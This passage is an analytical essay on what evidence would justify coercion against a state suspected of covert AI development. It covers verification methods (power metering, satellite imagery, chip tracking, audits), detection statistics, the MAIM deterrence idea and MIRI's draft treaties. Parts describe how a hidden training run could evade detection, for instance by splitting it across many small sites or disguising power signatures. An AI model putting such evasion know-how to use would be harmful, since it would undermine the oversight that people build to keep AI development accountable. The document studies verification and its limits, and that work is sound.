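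An independent panel with security clearances could read the raw reports before a decision. The WMD Commission found the faults in the case against Iraq two years after the invasion. A similar panel in January 2003 might have asked who had met Curveball and whether anyone had compared the aluminium tubes with Iraq's rockets. Such a panel would need the power to demand documents and interview dissenters, because otherwise officials could show it only the reports that supported them. The choice of members is equally important, as Team B's exaggerated estimates of Soviet weapons showed. Even a good panel would do more to protect a government from its mistakes than to convince foreigners, who have little reason to trust the accuser's citizens.

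Commercial satellites let outsiders check some claims without anyone's permission. In 1962 nobody in the Council chamber could buy independent images of San Cristóbal, but private analysts now publish their own images of Pickaxe Mountain. This reduces the accuser's control over what others see, though governments can still restrict access, as the United States did in October 2001 when it bought exclusive rights to one company's best images of Afghanistan. Images also cannot establish what is happening underground or what a leader has decided.

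The strongest argument against outside review is that it takes time. Stevenson told the Security Council that one missile site had gone up in 24 hours, and that the Soviet Union had already announced it would veto a resolution. But he was defending a naval quarantine, which the United States could lift if it was wrong. His argument is a good reason to act quickly with a limited measure while asking for outside review, but a weaker reason to launch a strike that destroys what reviewers would need to examine.

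### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), proposed that governments answer for their evidence before and after a preventive attack. A government that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to have an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators found it had misstated the facts or used disproportionate force, it would face penalties. States that had opposed an attack would also face penalties if they proved wrong. If the Council blocked the attack, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own rules for review.

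Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a powerful state deposit compensation money beforehand so that it cannot later refuse to pay. At present, a state that claims self-defence under Article 51 reports on its own conduct, and the article sets no penalty for a poor justification.

The decision theorists' formula shows why a penalty for being wrong might help. With a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, as in the earlier example, the government should act only if it is more than 25 percent likely to be right. If it ignores four-fifths of the harm because foreigners suffer it, it will act at about 6 percent. A penalty of 0.8 would bring its threshold back to 25 percent.

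The veto is a serious obstacle, because a permanent member could block an unfavourable review of its own war. Buchanan and Keohane propose that the Council agree in advance to treat the review as procedural, so that any nine members could decide it. But permanent members have traditionally claimed a veto over whether a matter is procedural, so they would have to give up that power first. The coalition of democracies would avoid Russian and Chinese vetoes, but its approval would not make an attack legal under the Charter, and democracies disagreed about Iraq.

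Presenting evidence beforehand could also warn the target to move its equipment. A closed session would reduce this danger, though perhaps not by much, since fifteen governments would still see the evidence. The later review deals better with selective release of evidence, because investigators can look for facts the accuser left out. They can do this most easily after an invasion, as in Iraq, where the occupiers could search the whole country. After an air strike, the target state still controls the ruins and can bury them, as Syria did at Al Kibar.

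*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, makes moral objections to the argument that preventive force can be justified. McMahan's point about conscripts is one such objection, which no review of the evidence could answer. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, which no state has agreed to be bound by, is therefore better for restraining governments that would otherwise attack on their own authority than for giving them permission to attack.

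### What has followed mistaken action

The people responsible for the case against Iraq suffered few formal consequences. George W. Bush and Tony Blair both won re-election. Tenet resigned in 2004 and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. The Chilcot inquiry criticised British ministers severely, but it reported thirteen years after the invasion and had no power to punish anyone. In 2017 the High Court in London blocked an attempt to prosecute Blair because English law has no crime of aggression. The International Criminal Court has been able to try leaders for that crime since July 2018, but generally not nationals of non-member states such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

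Compensation has depended more on the victim's power than on the strength of the case. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said that the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. It paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed an officer. The United States never paid for the Al-Shifa factory, which its missiles had destroyed nine months earlier.

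## Detecting a covert AI programme

Once experts had explained the photographs of nuclear missile sites that Stevenson showed the Security Council in 1962, few people could doubt the sites' purpose. A photograph of a data centre reveals much less about its purpose. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same computer chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

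Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which process enormous amounts of data, often for months. A state might hide such a training run in a known data centre, or hide the data centre itself. It might also hide research that needs few chips, such as the search for better training methods.

| What a state might hide | What outsiders might notice | What they would probably still not know |
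|---|---|---|
| a large training run | heavy, steady power use at a known site | which model the site is training, and why |
| an undeclared data centre | construction, cooling equipment, power lines | what the computers are doing |
| diverted chips | gaps in sales and customs records | where the chips are and who uses them |
| a military project in a civilian facility | purchases, staff movements, informants' reports | how far the work has gone |
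| research that needs few chips | hiring, leaks, informants' reports | almost everything |

### The traces of a large training run

Most proposals for detecting covert AI work concentrate on compute, the processing power used to train or run models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but compute depends on physical equipment that inspectors can count and that few companies can make. TSMC alone manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. The chips also need a building, technicians, a large power supply and cooling equipment.

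If a state puts 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place and each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the figure at about 130 megawatts, and the assumptions in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) give about 160. The H100 is no longer the newest AI chip, but researchers still use it as a unit of computing power. FutureSearch estimates that each of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips draws 3.1 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would draw 310 megawatts, though they would probably also do the work of more than 200,000 H100s.

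A site drawing 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 117,000 American homes, so it is hard to overlook, but high power use alone is not incriminating. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and many of them run ordinary internet services. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. An outsider who knew only how much power a site used could not tell whether it held AI chips or, if it did, whether they were training models or processing customers' queries.

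### Methods of detection

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and group them by whose agreement they need.

| Method | Whose agreement it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| satellite and infrared images | nobody's | they show only the outside of a building |
| whistleblowers | nobody's | they may be mistaken, biased or afraid to speak |
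| energy monitoring | nobody's, in principle | other industries also use a lot of power |
| customs records | nobody's | they miss chips made at home |
| financial intelligence | nobody's | many large purchases are innocent |
| data centre inspections | the suspected state's | the host may have time to conceal things |
| chip factory inspections | the host state's | inspectors need rare expertise |
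| inspections of AI developers | the suspected state's | developers can quickly change or hide software |
| tracking the location of chips | that of the states that make chips | older chips have no tracking device |
| chips that report forbidden uses | that of the states that make chips | engineers still have to develop them |

Energy monitoring fits the first group only loosely. A government can see some power lines from space, but it can usually get another country's detailed electricity records only by spying. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore classify it as needing the electricity company's cooperation.

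Satellite images work well for detecting large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software searching the images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 H100s and needs conspicuous cooling equipment for such a small building. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to conceal them, but could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 if a state did try. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

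Chip sales give a rough limit on how much a state could be hiding. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips. The other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden, because the catalogue includes only large sites that the group could confirm from public sources.

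Large numbers of chips can be smuggled without being noticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. Indictments and news reports accounted for nearly 300,000. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power left no public evidence. But even a documented shipment proves only that someone broke American export rules. The chips may be in an ordinary commercial data centre, and the Chinese government may not have been involved.

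Public records sometimes show who is using advanced chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses thousands of Chinese military procurement documents to show that the armed forces are buying advanced American chips and AI models trained on such chips. These documents are better evidence of military use than satellite images. However, a government would presumably not advertise for suppliers for a project it wanted to keep secret.

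Informants may be the only way for outsiders to learn a project's purpose, and they matter most for research that needs little equipment. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and available within a year. But an accuser would have to establish whether an informant was reliable, like Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, or a fabricator, like Curveball, who invented claims about Iraq's.

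### How likely inspectors are to find a hidden project

Developers used to need all the chips for a training run in one place, because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let separate sites work longer between exchanges. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI development by watching large data centres. Training spread over many sites undermines that assumption.

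Parshall estimated how many random inspections the United States would need to catch such a project on its own territory. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or arithmetic operations. In one of Parshall's cases, a secret training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes two years and uses about 130 sites with 16 H100 chips each. About 235,000 commercial and industrial sites in the country use enough electricity to conceal 16 of these chips.

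A single random inspection would have about one chance in 1,800 of finding one of the 130 sites. Inspectors would need to make about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year for two years, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A secret training run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of detecting it. Spreading a large project over many small sites therefore does not make it safe from detection, because discovering one site may expose the rest.

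These figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right site, that the electricity meters are accurate and that nobody generates power off the grid. The experience of the Canadian utility BC Hydro gives some support for using meters. It compared readings from different parts of its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, many of whom used about as much electricity as one of Parshall's small sites, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. But BC Hydro was searching its own network. A government that suspects a foreign rival cannot read the rival's meters or send thousands of inspectors to buildings chosen at random, so Parshall's estimate applies mainly to a state enforcing a rule at home.

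A 95 percent target does not follow from the mathematics either. Parshall calls the choice "largely a political decision" that should depend on what the violator stands to gain. If the benefit of a secret model to a state would be nine times the harm from the penalty, the state has a reason to cheat unless its chance of being caught is above 90 percent.

### What an alarm would prove

Suppose an agreement covers 200 large data centres and two of them are breaking its rules. A monitoring test flags 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant sites. On average it flags 1.8 violators and 9.9 of the 198 compliant sites, so only about 15 percent of the flagged sites are violators.

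Even a test that caught every violator would raise the share of flagged sites that are guilty only to 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent. If monitors applied a second, independent test of the original accuracy to the flagged sites, about 77 percent of those that failed both would be guilty. To be independent, the second test would have to draw on different evidence from the first, as with intelligence reports.

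A 15 percent chance of guilt is a good reason to inspect a site, but not to bomb it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation first. That would suit a test like this one, because most inspections would clear the site and a clean result wouldn't embarrass anyone. But hiring the inspectors could be difficult, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

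According to Parshall, Tom Kimpson and colleagues found in 2026 that the pattern of a data centre's power use can distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Developers might learn to disguise that pattern, so Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a related method over five rounds of attempts to defeat it. The method uses chip signals that do not expose the model or its data. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a site was training some model.

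### What a cooperating state could prove

The verification reports reach their most optimistic conclusions about states that want to show they are keeping an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and rules must cover even secret military and intelligence work. They still conclude that within a few years, if states made a serious effort, they could verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute. They do not think states could do so today, and they are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons.

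In one method, which resembles an audit, the operator of a data centre records every job its chips perform. Inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period and check that the recorded jobs account for nearly all of that chip time. They then rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, to confirm the records. The site passes if too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run.

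The audit has to be very thorough at a large site. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for 95 percent of them, 3.6 million remain unexplained. At the speed Parshall assumes for an H100, that is enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as much as the most powerful models of 2024 took to train. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so the same audit could be thorough enough for one agreement but not for another.

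Experts disagree about how soon chips could do some of this checking themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the methods they describe need years of development, but argue that human inspectors could often do the work in the meantime. They would also rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre to test the technology.

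Rodriguez and Cox are optimistic about a verified agreement between the United States and China. They say that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But the remaining 1 percent is still large. If the world has 20.2 million advanced chips, it is about 200,000, twice as many as in the 140-megawatt example. The claim about smuggled chips is more persuasive if states also track new chips, because a hidden stock would then grow old while declared data centres kept expanding. However, a covert project might not need to keep up if a less advanced model were dangerous enough.

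### When less compute is enough

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that for language models this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that now takes 100,000 chips would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and its data centre would be too small for satellites to recognise reliably. The most advanced models might still need enormous sites, but a rule meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would become harder to enforce each year.

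A developer can also improve a model's performance without a new training run. Some models give better answers when they use more compute on each question, so a state could train a model within the agreed limit and then get better performance from it than those who set the limit expected. Monitors who looked only for large training runs would miss this. The extra compute still requires chips and electricity, but it looks much like ordinary commercial use.

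### Better monitoring and better spying

The reports on verification mostly cover what engineers could build, while Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers whether rival governments would accept it. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check a declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those facts could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its military. Coe and Vaynman described the same danger in weapons inspections.

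Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at drawing other conclusions from the same data, and a rival can store the data until it has better software. A state that fears this will hand over less data. The other side then becomes less sure that the state is complying and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. A technically better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

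Daley also argues that science alone cannot decide how much checking is adequate. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban could also point out that a country might muffle an explosion in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to use hypothetical evasions in the same way.

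Harack and colleagues partly answer the fear of spying by designing their schemes to protect secrets. Both states would inspect a shared data centre and its software, which would check the records and report only whether the rules had been followed. Daley wants something similar, with proof for the inspected state of what the monitors collected and kept. But he doubts that such safeguards can control what an intelligence service works out by combining the results with satellite images, hiring records and other sources. Harack and colleagues may be right that the technology can work, but a government may still refuse it because nobody can tell it exactly what a rival would learn.

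Daley still thinks monitoring is worth having if it gives enough warning for the other side to respond. He suggests that the two countries' experts start testing the methods together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, which he considers far too slow for AI. The monitoring would also have to be fast. If it detects a forbidden run only after the state has trained the model and copied it elsewhere, the other side can no longer prevent it.

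## When evidence of covert AI development would justify coercion

No treaty in force in December 2026 forbids states from developing advanced AI, so proof that a state had secretly trained a very powerful model would not show that it had broken a rule. Iraq, Syria and Iran, by contrast, had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so each could breach an obligation by hiding a nuclear plant.

### The missing prohibition

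The most closely related negotiations concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UN Talks on AI Killer Robots End With No Binding Rules*. About 100 countries had wanted to negotiate binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel were opposed, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. Even a treaty limiting armies' use of these weapons would not restrict which models a state may train. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but its parties need not apply it to national security work.

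Campaigners are still asking for a ban on superintelligent AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to act before another warning. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

Some secret AI work could still break existing law. For example, a state that trained a model to design biological weapons might breach the Biological Weapons Convention. But the accuser would have to prove that the state was working on weapons, and a photograph of a data centre would not prove this.

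A government has no basis for countermeasures unless the other state has breached an international obligation. It may still refuse to sell chips, and the Security Council could declare a secret project a threat to the peace. Vitoria would not have considered the project itself a just cause for war, because it would not yet have wronged anyone.

### What governments have done about chips

The United States has acted mainly against companies and smugglers, under its own export laws. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, on the Entity List. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. The notices gave brief reasons, chiefly that these organisations were helping to modernise China's armed forces, but did not include the evidence. Zhipu said the decision had no factual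 basis. Chinese military procurement records make the general accusation plausible, but an outsider cannot tell from the notices how strong the case against Zhipu was.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export the chips to China and elsewhere. The pleas are strong evidence of smuggling, but they do not establish who meant to use the chips or for what.

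On the day of that announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. The smugglers had still broken the law, but it was an American law that Washington could relax at will, and China had never promised to do without the chips.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage to discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. The measures they describe escalate from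 spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Their chapter on deterrence sets no standard of proof, because in their account a rival's belief that a project is too dangerous is enough to prompt an attack. A later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), says that AI projects are sabotaged "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". It adds that sabotage can deter even if nobody can establish who did it. That may be true, but a government that sabotages anonymously never has to show anyone its evidence.

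MAIM is partly a prediction of what frightened governments will do, which needs no standard of proof, but Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend that governments organise their policy around it. They do want those governments to be better informed, and argue that a state could use the threat of attack to demand inspections rather than rely on spying alone.

### Treaties that would enforce a halt

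Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in 2023 for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He was describing a case in which members had intelligence that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, but he did not specify how reliable that intelligence had to be.

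MIRI researchers have since drafted the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both drafts would let a state use force on "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence or is about to, but neither defines "credible evidence".

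| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | a rival sees an imminent threat | the rival | strikes, then wider hostilities |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | intelligence about a rogue data centre | members of the moratorium | airstrike |
| Scher and colleagues, inspection | "credible information" | the United States and China, jointly | access within 24 hours |
| Book website, inspection | "credible information" | a majority of a 15-member council | access within 24 hours |
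| Both drafts, force | "credible evidence" | any member, with review afterwards | military action |

These drafts require more agreement to inspect a site than to attack it. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site, but the United States could then attack the site on its own judgement. The drafts do describe force as a last resort, and except in an emergency they require sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. If the council later finds the attack unnecessary or disproportionate, it can call for sanctions against the attacker. The drafts would fix much of this if they required an inspection, or at least the refusal of one, before any strike that could wait.

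The draft agreement also makes intent much easier to prove. Anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Among states that have accepted the limit, this is a reasonable way to stop a violator from arguing endlessly about motives. But the limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. A state that secretly repeated that work would break the agreement, but this would be little evidence that it wanted to create superintelligence.

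The draft treaties would apply the same rules to states that never joined. A treaty cannot create duties for such states, and its members cannot give themselves a right to attack that the UN Charter denies them. The drafts rely on Article 51, stating that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence, but this assumes that the article permits pre-emption, which lawyers dispute. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but the strikes are evidence of state practice and do not establish that such attacks are lawful.

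Daley prefers milder penalties. He proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the penalties for it, starting with closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. These penalties would be easier to reverse if the accusation proved false, but they might not stop a government that thought a superintelligence was worth any sacrifice.

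### The dispute over red lines

A deterrent threat works best when both sides know what will set it off. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks for red lines that rivals have clearly communicated and can monitor, such as training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. It also notes that AI projects would need security good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage them.

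Hendrycks proposes automated AI research as the threshold for coercion. He and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified if a large fleet of AIs were designing their own successors without human help. MIRI replies that this is very late to intervene, and that AI will take over research gradually, so no single step would plainly cross the threshold. Outsiders would also probably need an informant to learn whether people were still directing the research.

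Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether a great power could identify the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they argue that any race to superintelligence creates this danger and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections, discussions of red lines and graduated responses.

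MIRI considers it circular to seek inspections by threatening to attack a rival that crosses the line, because the government needs those inspections to learn whether the rival has crossed it. The government would instead have to either threaten a target other than a dangerous AI project, which MIRI compares to blackmail, or offer something in return for inspections. The United States made such an offer to North Korea, proposing a potato project when it wanted access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

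Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line lies. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed. A state could cross a line about automated research without any visible sign, and a rival could wrongly believe that the state had crossed it.

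Critics also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, observes that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. A state threatened with sabotage may as well continue and hope to escape it. MIRI adds that sabotage usually causes only delay. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, damaged perhaps 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful, and that repeated sabotage would show the rival how seriously others took the danger.

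They infer too much from a rival's efforts to protect its data centres. If it ignored demands for transparency and kept hardening its sites after several rounds of sabotage, they write, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But repeated sabotage would give a state reason to protect its sites even if it were not seeking dominance. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is seeking dominance, and that 90 percent of states seeking dominance would harden their sites, as would 70 percent of those that were merely frightened. The hardening would then raise the probability that the rival is seeking dominance to 24 percent.

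Everyone involved also has to understand the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that in any such system someone may not know about the threat. A government that thought of its data centre as an ordinary industrial site might treat a strike on it as the start of a war.

### An undeclared site, smuggled chips and a defector

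Suppose satellites find an unannounced new site in a rival country that draws about 140 megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Court records trace smuggled chips to a trading company that supplies the site. A defector who says he worked there as an engineer claims that the army is training a model to disable other countries' defences. The rival has signed no agreement limiting AI.

The images show that the site exists, and the court records make it fairly likely that it holds AI chips. Calling it "undeclared" adds little, because the rival had no duty to declare it. The claims about hostile intent and timing depend almost entirely on the defector's account.

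Assume that one in ten such sites houses a covert military project. Nine in ten of those projects would use smuggled chips, but so would six in ten commercial sites in a country that cannot buy the chips legally. Assume also that there is an even chance that the defector is inventing his story, as Curveball did, and that if he is honest he is as reliable as the 90 percent source in the earlier examples.

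| Evidence | Chance of a covert military project |
|---|---|
| the site alone | 10 percent |
| the site and the smuggled chips | 14 percent |
| the same, with the untested defector | 22 percent |
| the same, if checks show that the defector is honest | 60 percent |
| the same, with a second, independent source | 93 percent |
| the untested defector, then an inspection that finds nothing | 5 percent |

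The last row assumes that inspectors would discover a real project four times out of five and would never raise a false alarm.

The evidence easily meets the export-control standard. The court records contain specific facts about the trading company, so the United States could put it on the Entity List without relying on the defector. It could probably list the site's operator too, if it could identify one. Listing them would make replacements and spare parts harder to buy, but it would not recover the smuggled chips.

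The decision theorists' formula sets a different probability threshold for each measure. If a correct strike does three times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, as assumed earlier, the threshold for a strike is a 25 percent probability that the covert programme exists. On the current evidence the probability is 22 percent, which is too low for a strike but above the roughly 12 percent at which sanctions become worthwhile. If the defector proves honest, the probability rises to 60 percent, which would justify a strike over doing nothing. It would not quite justify striking before an inspection if the government had an 80 percent chance of acting effectively afterwards, because the threshold would then be 62.5 percent.

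That 80 percent may be too optimistic for AI. Once the engineers finish training a model, they can copy it, and bombing the original building would then destroy the chips but leave the copies. If the government had only a 10 percent chance of acting effectively after an inspection, the threshold for striking at once would fall to about 27 percent. If the engineers had already copied the model, a strike might achieve so little that no amount of proof would justify it. The government therefore needs to know how far the training has progressed, perhaps more than it needs a second witness to the training's purpose.

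By this calculation, secretly corrupting the training run looks more attractive than a strike. If it did half as much good and a tenth as much harm, it would be worth doing at any probability above about 6 percent. States disagree about whether a cyber operation that damages nothing is unlawful. If it is, the accuser cannot justify it as a countermeasure, because the rival has breached no obligation. The rival might also discover the sabotage and move its project somewhere harder to find.

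Under the law of self-defence, even the 93 percent case would not justify bombing the site. It would establish a capability and perhaps a hostile purpose, but not a specific attack expected soon. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They are proposing a new norm, as they partly acknowledge when they predict that norms will adapt. Under present law, a fearful government would have a stronger case if it intercepted an order to use the model against its power grid or nuclear forces, and no peaceful measure could stop the attack in time. The ability to copy the finished model strengthens the last-window argument, but the government would still have to show what attack it was trying to prevent.

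The standard of moral certainty also rules out war on this evidence. Grotius required certainty about a neighbour's intentions, which an untested defector cannot provide. McHugh and Callan's manual is more lenient about witnesses. If the defector was known to be truthful and competent and had seen written orders to attack, a government could argue that it met the manual's test. Feser would still ask whether the government was certain that war was the last resort, and it could not be certain of that if nobody had asked to visit the site.

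Proposing an inspection is therefore the most useful next step by all of these standards. The accuser could suggest an audit by a country both sides trust, limited to how the chips have been used. A refusal would be informative, but without a treaty it would not be a breach.

### When the stakes are catastrophic

Anyone who believes that a superintelligence could kill everyone will object that the stakes in this example are far too low. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments guard against much smaller dangers in the nuclear industry. If a correct strike did 99 times as much good as a mistaken one did harm, the threshold for striking would be 1 percent. The government could then have bombed the site when its estimate was still 10 percent, before it had heard of the smuggled chips or met the defector. Any large unexplained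 data centre would meet that threshold, with almost no intelligence work needed.

The 10 percent figure describes AI development as a whole, and experts disagree about it. The chance that any one site will cause a catastrophe is usually much smaller, and destroying that site does not remove the danger from the others. The strike could also cause a catastrophe, so high stakes do not remove the need for evidence that the project is real. Suppose a real covert project has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an equally bad war. If the strike would certainly stop the project, it is worthwhile only when the project is more than 20 percent likely to be real. If the chance of war is one in fifty, the threshold is 40 percent.

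If a small chance of catastrophe justifies the United States in bombing a Chinese data centre, it also justifies China in bombing American ones, which China could find without a defector's help. A low evidentiary threshold is therefore most dangerous to the countries with the largest and best-known AI projects. Luban's objection to preventive war is especially strong here, because each side can honestly believe that the other's project threatens its survival.

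Supporters of MAIM can accept the symmetry, since the threat is meant to be mutual. Two rivals that could each destroy the other's projects might both decide not to race. But this requires each to see roughly what the other is doing and to trust that it won't be attacked if it stays below the threshold. If either would bomb on a 1 percent suspicion, restraint offers little protection, and both have more reason to hide their data centres or strike first.

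The MIRI drafts answer the objection better, at least between members. The United States and China would accept the same limits and inspections, so neither would claim a right to build in secret what it would bomb the other for building. An undeclared 140-megawatt site would then be a violation in itself, whatever the defector said about its purpose, and the accuser could prove this by showing the site held more than 16 H100s. That would be a sound basis for demanding an inspection or imposing sanctions. Bombing the site would still require evidence that the danger was real and that no milder measure would work in time.

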